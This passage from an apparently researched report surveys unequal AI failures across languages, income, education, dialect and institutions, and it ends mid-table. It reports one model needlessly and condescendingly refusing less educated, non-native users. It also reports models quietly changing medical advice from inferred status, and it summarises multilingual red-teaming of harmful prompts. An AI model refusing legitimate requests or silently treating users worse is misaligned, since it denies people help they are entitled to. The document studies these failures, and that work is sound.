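The strongest evidence against the idea that models are simply safer in English comes from *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, which tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. It ran most of them at several randomness settings, for 61 configurations in all. Each configuration answered 315 harmful prompts ten times in each of ten languages, producing 1.9 million answers. An AI judge marked each answer safe or unsafe, and it agreed with two human evaluators on 93% to 97% of a sample.

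A raw failure rate can't show whether a bad result comes from the model, the language or a particular prompt. The study's item response model separates them, much as exam scoring separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions:

Probability of a safe answer = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| θ | The AI model's general tendency to answer safely |
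| δ | How much safer or less safe that AI model is in this language than in English |
| β | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| γ | How much harder the language makes things for every AI model and prompt |
| τ | How much harder this prompt is in this language than β and γ predict |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer AI models from less safe ones |

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50% and 2 becoming 88%. Suppose a model has θ = 2 and a prompt has α = 1 and β = 0. In English, where δ, γ and τ are set to zero, the chance of a safe answer is 88%. If δ is −0.5 and γ is 0.3 in Bengali, the sum is 2 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.2, and the chance falls to 77%. If the prompt is also badly translated and τ is 1.5, the sum falls to −0.3 and the chance to 43%. An evaluator who saw only the 43% might blame the model for the translation error.

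Separating these terms requires an assumption. The researchers picked the 40 prompts with the most similar results across languages and assumed that τ was close to zero for them. The full model then predicted answers fairly well in a language left out of the fitting (AUC 0.875), while simple averages by language did no better than guessing.

Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all 4 DeepSeek configurations and 2 of the 5 configurations of Anthropic's Claude. The raw failure rates show the same pattern, so it doesn't depend on the item response model. If language made no difference, English would be the least safe of the ten languages for about 6 of the 61 configurations by chance. But configurations of the same model are not independent evidence. When each model is counted once, English is the least safe language for 6 of 16 models,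 and 4 of those 6 are Grok models.

Grok's reversal of the expected pattern is too large to be noise. With about 50,000 answers per language, Grok failed 22.0% of the time in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. The versions that answer without reasoning first failed 35.4% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali. OpenAI's models followed the expected pattern more closely and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, this time including eight from OpenAI.

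### Could incomprehension or bad translation explain the reversal?

Grok might look safer in Bengali only because it doesn't understand the request. The researchers had another AI model search Grok's answers for signs of misunderstanding, and it found them in 2.2%. Removing these answers raised the failure rate to 16.1% in Javanese, 15.0% in Swahili and 12.5% in Bengali, still well below the 22.3% in English. The check would miss cases where a model vaguely understood a request and refused as a precaution. Even so, incomprehension is unlikely to explain most of the gap, unlike in the small open models that Nawal and colleagues examined.

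Translation errors are an even weaker explanation, since translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers rated 945 translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found 40 of them poor or unintelligible. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it up, and a question about selling drugs to children became one about selling medicine. Models answered the innocent versions and the judge marked many of the answers unsafe, which made the other languages look less safe than they were. Correcting these errors would tend to widen Grok's gap.

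Cultural differences may explain some of the remaining gaps. Among 30 well-translated prompts with unusually large gaps, native speakers found 12 that relied on foreign concepts, such as US social security numbers, or that seemed less threatening in their language.

The reversal remains unexplained, though the researchers suggest that developers may balance helpfulness and safety differently. The test also measures only one kind of error and counts refusing a harmless request as safe. A separate rating found that 45 of the 315 supposedly harmful prompts looked mostly or entirely harmless, including one about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Grok may thus protect Bengali speakers better than English speakers while also refusing them needlessly more often.

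### Ordinary questions about voting

Wrong answers to harmless questions also harm people. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), tested the election information that chatbots give. ISD is a non-profit that studies extremism and disinformation. In June 2026 the researchers asked six chatbots 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten US states, once in English and once in Spanish. Analysts compared the 900 answers in each language with official sources.

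In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. Every chatbot did worse in Spanish. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 from 64% to 50%, and Meta's Muse Spark from 61% to 38%. GPT-5.5's answers in Spanish were still accurate and complete more often than Muse Spark's answers in English.

About 10 of the 16 points came from answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline or an exception. The share of outdated or wrong answers rose from 12% to 18%. Any of these failures could prevent someone from casting a valid vote. But the chatbots rejected false claims about elections at similar rates in both languages.

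The overall gap of 16 points is probably real. It would be nearly three times the margin expected from sampling error even if the six chatbots' answers to the same question counted as only one observation. Its exact size is less certain, because the researchers asked each question only once per language and chose states where the rules were changing or disputed. They also reached five of the chatbots through a developer interface, which may lack safeguards found in the public apps.

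Spanish has plenty of training text, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. One possibility is that chatbots find fewer detailed Spanish pages about local election rules. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), from the news-rating company NewsGuard, found a similar problem with news. Ten leading chatbots produced more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English. The combined share of answers that contained a false claim or gave no response was more than half in both Russian and Chinese.

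### Moderation failures in Myanmar and Ethiopia

Facebook's moderation failures in Myanmar show how serious the consequences can be. From August 2017, Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the country. Reuters reported in 2018 that Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing problem posts in early 2015. Reuters also found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking Rohingya or other Muslims still on the site. Facebook's automatic translation had turned a Burmese call to kill Muslims into a sentence about a rainbow. UN investigators called the company's response slow and ineffective, and Facebook admitted that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence.

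In November 2021, attackers in Ethiopia killed Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, after Facebook posts identified him and made accusations against him. His son says that he reported the posts and that Facebook failed to remove them in time. The son sued Facebook's owner, Meta, in Kenya, where a court ruled in 2025 that it could hear the case. In 2022, the campaign group Global Witness submitted 12 advertisements containing hate speech in Amharic, and Facebook approved all of them. The group withdrew the advertisements before anyone could see them.

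These cases show that moderation failed, but not how much of the failure was due to language. In a similar test in Kenya, Facebook eventually approved hateful advertisements in English as well as Swahili. Staffing, the ranking of posts and the conduct of armies and militias also contributed to the harm. Many of the people in danger had never seen the posts.

### Which gaps are well supported

The evidence for a gap between languages is best for practical election information, where every chatbot tested did worse in Spanish and people checked the answers. The evidence is also good for attempts to override a model's instructions, though the joint test covered only two older models. Small open models often do much worse in languages with little training text, but their failures reflect both weak safety and weak comprehension.

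The leading developers' models differ in whether they refuse plainly harmful requests less reliably in other languages than in English. OpenAI's models tended to do worse in Swahili or Javanese, while Grok did worse in English. The model version also matters. Grok-3 gave unsafe answers only 1% of the time in *IndicSafe*, though that test used different prompts from the ones later Grok models answered badly in English.

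An estimate of burden therefore can't apply one multiplier to every low-resource language. For a Spanish speaker asking about voting, the estimate can use ISD's failure rates of 45% in Spanish and 29% in English or, ideally, the rates for the chatbot that person uses. For a Khmer speaker, the sycophancy study provides only a model's preference between two prepared answers, which can't be used as a failure rate for real conversations.

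## Safety failures by income, education and dialect

Chatbots can give different answers to people who write in the same language, depending on information the model has or infers about them. Researchers have found such differences by income, education, occupation and way of writing. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for differences between languages, because almost all of it comes from invented users and the direction of the difference varies between models.

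### How counterfactual profiles work

The main method is to keep the question the same and change only who seems to be asking it. An evaluator writes a request, such as a question about a persistent headache, then adds "I'm uninsured" to one copy, "I have private insurance" to a second, and nothing to a third. The evaluator sends each copy to the model many times and compares the answers. Since the copies are otherwise identical, the added words must have caused any difference larger than chance would explain.

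*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of signal about a user: names and similar surface markers, writing style and dialect, and facts that users state about themselves. A stated fact is the easiest to interpret, but a model may respond more carefully than usual when a prompt openly mentions something like race. A name is a more natural signal, but it can suggest class, ethnicity and gender at once. All three kinds matter more now that many assistants remember users between conversations, because a detail mentioned once can affect later answers.

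The method can't show how often real users get worse answers. Few people describe themselves before asking a question, and richer and poorer people ask about different things in different words. Abeliuk and colleagues cite research in which models struggled to infer users' backgrounds from realistic conversations.

Invented profiles also tend to exaggerate differences in how richer and poorer people write. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Reddit posts from communities about poverty and frugality with posts from communities about pastimes such as golf and sailing. By one common formula, the average post was at a grade 7.0 reading level in the first group and 7.2 in the second. Hobbies are a rough guide to income, but if real differences in writing are this small, a model will often have little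 basis for inferring a user's income from their writing.

### Less education and less fluent English

The best-known experiment used models that developers have since replaced. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 about science. They asked each question both with and without a short biography of the user before it.

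On questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native English speakers than with no user biography. Accuracy fell less consistently on science questions, where Claude did clearly worse for less educated users but GPT-4's small decline could have been due to chance. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

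Only Claude refused these users more often:

| Model | Refusals with no biography | Refusals for less educated, non-native users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 3.61% | almost 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |

Many of Claude's extra refusals were needless, since it answered the same questions correctly for other users. In one refusal, it told a user that the terminology seemed outside the experience of someone from a small village. The researchers judged 44% of its refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English. For less educated users from Iran or Russia, it also withheld answers on subjects such as nuclear power and women's health.

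Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that a language model wrote many of the biographies and that these may be caricatures, which could inflate the results. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current models, so its figures are a poor basis for estimating today's failure rates.

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) varied how the user writes instead of adding a biography. The researchers took real requests for writing help from Chinese-speaking users and had a model translate them into English of varying quality. They scored each translation from 1 to 4 on features such as content, vocabulary and mechanics (spelling and punctuation), and gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. Another AI model rated the answers out of 5.

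Each extra point on one of these features was associated with an answer scoring 0.04 to 0.14 points higher, depending on the feature. The difference between the bottom and top of the most influential scale was therefore about 0.42 points, twice the gain of about 0.21 points from a model ten times as large. The models rarely copied users' spelling mistakes, but they tended to match weak organisation and a narrow vocabulary, which is a problem for someone who wants help sounding fluent.

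Some of this loss may come from vague prompts rather than from how models treat non-native speakers. A prompt with a low content score is vague and undeveloped, and anyone who sends one is likely to get a worse answer. The AI judge's ratings also correlated only moderately with those of human reviewers (0.55). Lower quality in a writing task isn't always a safety failure, although a badly drafted letter to a landlord could be one.

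AI systems may also refuse people in low-status jobs too rarely. For *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) added the user's occupation to requests for help with illegal acts. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were all more likely to help users in less prestigious jobs. The effect is small. Wang and colleagues estimate that, for GPT-4o, a 50-point drop in occupational prestige would lower a 60% rate of safe answers to about 58%. They argue that the extra help creates legal risk for people who are least able to afford legal advice.

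### Explanations for richer and poorer students

Tutoring systems are supposed to adapt to the student, so a difference in their answers to different students may be intended. Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, tested whether models adapt to social background when they have no information about the student's performance. They invented 100 Indian and 100 American students and had four models choose or write explanations of mathematics and science problems for them. They measured the complexity of the explanations by averaging three readability formulas, which use features such as word and sentence length to estimate the school grade needed to understand a text.

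Differences by income were the most widespread. All four models gave more complex explanations to high-income students than to low-income ones, in both India and the United States. On problems from India's engineering entrance exam, GPT-4o mini wrote at a grade level of 11.1 for high-income Indian students and 10.7 for low-income ones. For American students, the levels were 11.2 and 10.6.

Three of the models also wrote more simply for Indian students who had been taught in Hindi or a regional language, even though every prompt was in English. Caste and race had no significant effect in most comparisons. But small differences added up, and the gap between the most privileged and the most disadvantaged combination of traits reached 2.55 grades.

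A simpler explanation can be a better one, and the study didn't measure whether the explanations were correct or helped anyone learn. In one example from the paper, explanations at very different reading levels contained the same error. The problem concerns a lamp and a capacitor in series on a 200-volt supply, with 100 volts across the lamp. Qwen 2.5 explained it at grade 18.7 to a wealthy student at an elite college and at grade 8.4 to a poor, disabled student from a rural area. Both times, it subtracted 100 from 200 to get the voltage across the capacitor. The correct figure is √(200² − 100²), or about 173 volts, because the two voltages peak at different times.

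The better evidence of unfair treatment concerns students at the Indian Institutes of Technology, who have all passed a highly competitive entrance exam. Passing it is good evidence of ability, and the models had that information. They still gave low- and middle-income students from disadvantaged castes explanations about 0.9 grades simpler than those they gave high-income, higher-caste classmates.

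### Names that suggest social status

A user's name alone can affect a model's answer, but the effect seems small and unstable. Abeliuk and colleagues asked three models in Spanish for advice on nine kinds of everyday task, giving the user a Chilean name associated with high or low status. Most differences were small and not statistically significant.

The clearest differences by user status were in employment advice. GPT-4o mini took a more positive tone with high-status users, and an AI judge rated its answers to them as somewhat more helpful. Qwen 2.5 was more positive towards low-status users, and the newer Qwen 3.6 showed no significant difference in tone. The researchers made many comparisons across tasks, models and measures without correcting for all of them together, so some of the significant results may be due to chance. Even if the differences are real, their direction varied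 between models, so an evaluator couldn't assume that low-status names lead to worse advice.

### Medical advice for richer and poorer patients

Studies of medical advice find larger differences, with more serious consequences. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes the largest study, published by Mahmud Omar and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, presenting each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended advanced tests such as CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further testing for low-income patients.

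In an earlier version of the study, with 500 cases, the size of the effect varied by model and by type of recommendation. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, scored the amount of testing each model recommended. Describing a patient as high-income raised the score by 7.4% in one Qwen model and 3.5% in a smaller one. Urgency ratings differed significantly in only two models, and no difference was larger than about 3%. The largest differences were in mental health. GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for homeless patients than for patients with no stated background.

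*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* found a similar pattern in patients with digestive complaints. The odds that a model would recommend a mental health assessment were about 1.5 times as high for low-income and unemployed patients as for the comparison group.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with the newer GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* and found no improvement over GPT-4o. For several disadvantaged groups, GPT-5 rated cases as more urgent but recommended less advanced testing.

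Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, tested triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. Each invented patient reported the same two weeks of headaches, blurred vision and morning nausea, which can be signs of dangerous pressure inside the skull. Wong varied what the patient said about insurance, work or housing. In a separate test, the patient gave only a US ZIP code, from either a rich or a poor area. The table shows how often each model sent the patient to an emergency room:

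| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Poor minus rich ZIP codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23% (nicer postcode) | 73% (public housing) | 11.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% (private insurance) | 100% (uninsured) | −0.1 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 87% (two jobs, no insurance) | 100% (uninsured) | 2.0 points |

Gemini and Claude sent poorer patients to emergency care more often. GPT's result is only suggestive, because its rates were all high and the lowest was for a patient with two jobs and no insurance. Each rate in the first two columns comes from 30 answers, so Gemini's 23% could plausibly be between 12% and 41%, and its 73% between 56% and 86%. In the much larger ZIP code test, Gemini referred patients from the poorer area more often in all six pairs, while the other two models showed no reliable effect.

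Wong's result is consistent with the finding about scans, because a model can send a poor patient to hospital sooner and also recommend fewer tests on arrival, as GPT-5 did for some disadvantaged groups.

### When different treatment is a failure

Good medical care can include giving insured and uninsured patients different advice. US emergency departments must treat people whether or not they can pay, and advice to see a specialist next week is useless to someone who can't get an appointment. So an experienced doctor might well send an uninsured patient to the emergency room and tell an insured one to call their own doctor that day.

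Wong accepts that the referrals may be right but objects to how the models reached them. A ZIP code describes an area, and many people in poor areas have good insurance. Gemini never mentioned income, cost or location in 2,100 answers to patients who gave a ZIP code, so a patient could not have corrected a false assumption. These symptoms also need urgent assessment regardless of the patient's income.

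The last objection matters most because it reverses which group is worse off. If everyone with these symptoms should go to an emergency room, Gemini failed 36% of patients from rich ZIP codes and 25% of those from poor ones. But if a prompt doctor's appointment is enough, poorer patients get more unnecessary emergency referrals, and the bills that come with them. Wong's experiment can't settle this because it used one set of symptoms and no clinicians decided which referral was correct. An audit with correct answers should separately count patients sent to less urgent care than they need and those sent to more urgent care, as *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) proposes to do for children.

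The difference in scans is harder to justify. A patient's income doesn't change what a scan would reveal, and if cost is a problem, the patient or doctor should hear about it. Even so, the gap doesn't show which group got the right amount of testing, because rich patients may have had scans they didn't need.

Given these objections, one workable test is that a model can reasonably adjust its advice to someone's circumstances if the person has stated them, they affect what the person can do, and the answer explains the adjustment. Its judgement of how dangerous the symptoms are should stay the same. A model that tells an uninsured patient that the emergency room has to treat them passes this test, but Gemini failed it by changing its response based on a ZIP code without saying so.

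Developers can reduce the unexplained differences, though not reliably. When Wong added an instruction to judge urgency independently of occupation, insurance and address, Claude's gap for stated circumstances disappeared and Gemini's fell from 50 points to 17. Gemini's ZIP code gap fell by about half overall but grew in one of the six pairs.

A system can also treat groups equally and still be unsafe. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service. Three physicians first agreed on the correct urgency of 60 cases, and the researchers then varied details such as race, gender, and lack of insurance or transport. According to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under triages high risk emergencies in structured evaluation*, the service rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, but race, gender and barriers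 to care had no significant effect. With 960 answers spread over 16 conditions, the study could have missed a modest gap between groups.

### Dialect

Dialect is harder to test than income because changing the dialect changes the wording of the request, so an evaluator has to match the two versions by meaning.

The first prominent evidence came from content moderation. Besides running the labelling experiment described earlier, Maarten Sap and colleagues tested classifiers trained on widely used collections of labelled tweets. Their 2019 paper reported that these classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Human annotators had marked such tweets as offensive more often, and the classifiers learned this pattern from their labels. A filter with this flaw removes harmless posts because of the dialect they are written in.

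In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked about the person who had written each one. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, were more likely to convict them or sentence them to death. When asked about Black people directly, however, the models gave much more favourable descriptions. Training on human feedback widened this gap, so a test that only asks about race directly could miss the bias triggered by dialect.

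No court should decide a case from a few lines of someone's writing, so the experiment is better evidence of an association inside the models than of the rate of wrong decisions. The association would matter most where a model judges people from free text, for example in job applications.

There is much less evidence on later models. Abeliuk and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kearney and others in which linguistic markers of a user's social background changed the facts models stated, but they describe writing style and dialect as underexplored. Estimating the burden on speakers of African American English would therefore need new tests.

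### Free and paid versions

Poorer users might also get worse answers because they use free or cheaper versions of a chatbot with weaker models. This is plausible, but there seems to be no good evidence on how much harm it causes. Measuring the harm would require failure rates for each version and the incomes of the people who use it. Outsiders can test the versions, but usually only the company knows who uses them.

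The indirect evidence is mixed. Zhou and colleagues found that larger models gave better answers on average, so people restricted to small models probably get worse ones. But a more capable model doesn't necessarily treat groups more equally. GPT-5 varied its medical recommendations by background at least as much as GPT-4o did, and the larger Qwen3Guard was hardly better than the smaller one at recognising hate speech in Arabic. Paying for a better model could therefore reduce a user's overall risk without narrowing the gap between groups.

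Organisations also choose between cheap and expensive models. Wong tested the cheaper models that companies would most likely build into a high-volume triage service, not the developers' flagship models. A patient who uses such a service gets whichever model the deployer has paid for, regardless of what the patient could afford.

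## Institutions with little capacity to check their AI systems

The same faulty AI system can do far more harm in one institution than in another, depending on whether anyone tests it, notices its errors and reverses them. Suppose two benefit offices buy the same fraud-detection system, which would wrongly flag 500 claims a month in each. The first office tests it on past claims before launch and cuts the errors to 250 a month. Staff find and fix the remaining fault after two months, by which time the system has wrongly flagged 500 people. Appeals clear 80% of them, leaving 100 with an uncorrected decision. The second office doesn't test the system and takes twelve months to notice the fault, by which time it has wrongly flagged 6,000 people. Appeals clear 20% of them, leaving 4,800 with an uncorrected decision.

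In this invented example, the second office's claimants suffer 48 times as many uncorrected errors from the same software. Skipping the test doubles the number, slow monitoring multiplies it by six, and weak recourse multiplies it by four. The three weaknesses need different remedies. An office with a generous appeals process but no monitoring, for instance, could keep reversing the same mistake for years without asking what caused it.

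### Hospitals that don't test their models

Hospitals need to test predictive models locally because a model that works for one set of patients can fail for another. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that an outside test gave the model an AUC of only 0.63, far below the advertised figure. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* tested a federal model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. The model did poorly in Maryland and Florida when used as supplied. Retraining it on local data improved its predictions and reduced the differences between groups of patients.

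Many US hospitals use predictive models without testing them on their own data. In *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 national survey and found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, for example to identify high-risk patients or schedule appointments. Healthcare Dive reported that 61% of these hospitals tested accuracy on their own data and 44% checked for bias. The 44% figure seems to count only hospitals that checked all or most of their models, while 73% had checked at least a few in the same survey year.

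Hospitals were more likely to test AI for accuracy and bias if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or had built their own models. Other hospitals may lack money or technical staff, underestimate the potential harm, or believe that nobody requires them to test, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

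By the 2024 survey, the share of hospitals testing all or most of their models had risen from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. Independent hospitals did not share in the improvement in accuracy testing:

| | Hospitals in a larger system | Independent hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Used predictive AI, 2024 | 86% | 37% |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy, 2023 | 66% | 44% |
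| Tested all or most models for accuracy, 2024 | 76% | 41% |
| Checked all or most models for bias, 2024 | 62% | 31% |
| Monitored all or most models after launch, 2024 | 62% | 38% |

Only about 170 independent hospitals in the 2024 sample used predictive AI, so the fall from 44% to 41% could be due to chance. Some of these hospitals may also have been new users that had not yet begun testing. The difference between the two columns is too large to be explained by chance or by new users.

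However, independent hospitals use these models much less. About 22% of all independent hospitals used predictive AI without testing most of it for accuracy (37% × 59%), almost the same as the 21% of hospitals in larger systems (86% × 24%). For bias, the share using unchecked models was higher among hospitals in larger systems, at 33% compared with 26%. A patient at an independent hospital is therefore less likely to encounter a model, but a model in use there is less likely to have been checked. Rural hospitals and those in deprived areas were also less likely to use models at all, according to Nong and colleagues, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

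Low use of AI may not protect these patients for much longer. In the 2025 survey, 81% of hospitals used some form of AI, and the share using generative AI had risen from 32% to 77% in a year (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). The most common use was writing up notes from recordings of appointments.

All of these surveys rely on hospitals' own reports. They count a hospital that ran a single crude test the same as one that tested carefully, and they don't record whether any patient was harmed.

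### Three welfare systems that took years to correct

The best-documented failures of monitoring and recourse come from welfare agencies, and they involved technology much simpler than current AI. Michigan and Australia applied fixed rules, and the Netherlands combined strict rules with a statistical risk score. Their error rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a newer system would go wrong. These cases are more useful as evidence of what happens after a system makes a mistake.

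Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013. The system compared claimants' records with employers' to find discrepancies, in some cases by spreading a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that people no longer checked once their benefits had ended. If the claimant didn't answer in time, the system could record fraud by default. The agency demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and it could take the debt from wages and tax refunds. A later state review found that 85% of 40,195 fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44% of 22,589 findings that involved staff.

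Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, began in 2015. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and assumed that the person had earned that amount every fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claimed benefits for the other half, while out of work. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so this person appears to have hidden income while on benefits. Recipients then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

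The Dutch tax authority began using a risk score in 2013 to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should review. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that having a non-Dutch nationality raised the score, and that reviewers weren't told why a claim had scored high. Parents also came under suspicion in other ways, and it's unclear how many of the victims the score selected. Officials often reclaimed the whole benefit over a small error, such as a missing signature, which left some families owing tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

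| | Michigan | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 85% of automated fraud findings, 44% of those with some staff involvement | All debts based on averaging alone were unlawful | No reliable rate for the risk score |
| Scale | About 44,000 wrong findings | About 433,000 people | About 40,000 parents recognised as victims |
| When the practice ended | 2015, after about 2 years | 2019, after about 4 years | 2019, after more than a decade of reclaiming whole benefits |
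| Money returned | About US$21 million in refunds and a US$20 million settlement | About A$751 million in refunds, with settlements of A$112 million and A$475 million | At least €30,000 for each recognised parent |

The harm continued after the practice ended, because compensation took years. Michigan claimants sued in 2015, but the state did not agree to settle until 2022, and a court approved the settlement in 2024. Australia agreed to its second settlement in September 2025, nearly six years after it abandoned averaging. The Dutch compensation scheme began in 2020 and was still handling claims in 2025.

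Earlier checks could have stopped Robodebt. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that lawyers had told officials in 2014 that averaging was not a lawful basis for debts. In 2017, a tribunal member began ruling against such debts. These rulings gave a few people recourse, but the department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. Other recipients could not learn from the rulings because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level.

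Dutch parents could go to court, but the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Human review also helped less than one might expect. Dutch reviewers did not know the reasons for a score, so they had little basis for questioning it, and Michigan staff made wrong findings in 44% of the cases they handled.

These lessons about appeals and human review also apply to newer systems, which may be harder to correct. Once Australia accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could search its records for every debt calculated that way. If a caseworker uses a language model to summarise files, the errors may differ from file to file, with no single faulty rule to search for. The agency could find the people it had harmed only if it had kept each summary and the file it came from.

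### Invented citations in court

Anyone who uses a chatbot to write a court filing has to check it before submitting it, and some people have much less help than others. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. It contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

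People without lawyers account for most of the American entries. In October 2025, Pfefferkorn's *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* counted 160 cases involving them and 114 involving lawyers, which put their share at 58%. A year later, Vaquill AI (2026), which sells legal data, counted 885 and 587, or 60%. The lawyers in the database also tended to have few colleagues to check their work. About 90% of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. But small firms dominate the American legal profession, so this doesn't prove that their lawyers make the mistake more often.

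People without lawyers seem heavily overrepresented among the invented citations, if the 60% can be compared with the share of cases they bring. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that self-represented plaintiffs filed 16.94% of federal civil cases after ChatGPT's release, up from 11.33% before it, excluding prisoners' petitions.

The comparison doesn't give a failure rate, which would require the number of AI-assisted filings by each group. Nobody knows even roughly how those filings are split. If people without lawyers submitted 60,000 and lawyers 40,000, a 60% share of the cases would mean that both groups failed equally often. If the numbers were 20,000 and 80,000, people without lawyers would have failed six times as often as lawyers.

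Estimates of how many filings involve AI depend heavily on the method. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a detector that flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints in Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. After calibrating their detectors on filings from Charlotin's database, the researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined. Cohen-Sasson used a different method on federal complaints by people without lawyers and estimated that 13.9% of those not written on a standard form involved AI.

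It is also unknown how many invented citations go undetected. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) includes only decisions in which a court addressed the use of AI in more than a passing reference, so it omits citations that no judge or opponent noticed. People without lawyers will be overrepresented if judges read their filings more suspiciously, or underrepresented if their opponents seldom check them.

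There is better evidence that people without lawyers find it harder to check citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) used 92 prompts to ask eight successive versions of ChatGPT, each the default for free users in its time, to draft legal documents. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% in GPT-3.5 to 1.23% in the best version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, the newest version tested. Liu and colleagues point out that people without lawyers lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that chatbots invent cases.

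Part of this disadvantage is easy to remove. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool that shows whether a cited case exists, but finding out whether a later court overturned it generally still requires a paid subscription. Citations to overturned cases may become the more important problem, since citations to fictitious ones seem to be getting rarer. Robert reports that Charlotin's database recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the drop largely to better AI models, though courts may also be writing less about a familiar problem.

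The consequences can also be worse for someone without a lawyer. In one case in Charlotin's database, a Utah court ordered a lawyer to refund the client's fees for a petition that cited an invented case. In another, a Mississippi woman representing herself lost her federal claims against a police officer, partly as a penalty for invented citations. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but the Mississippi woman, unlike the Utah client, had nobody to recover her loss from.

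This evidence doesn't show that people without lawyers would be better off avoiding AI. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports that Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, has seen both better pleadings and invented cases from them. Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61.1% of complaints from people without lawyers that showed signs of AI and 53.6% of those that didn't. But the two groups may have had different kinds of claims, and some people might not have been able to file without AI.

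### Countries that can't run their own tests

A country can have skilled evaluators and still depend on others to test AI systems. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined this problem in twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. They asked who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computing power, data, money and access to models that it needed. The projects fell into three groups:

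| Pattern | Who designed the evaluation | Who controlled the resources | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders, sometimes with African partners | Outsiders | 4 |
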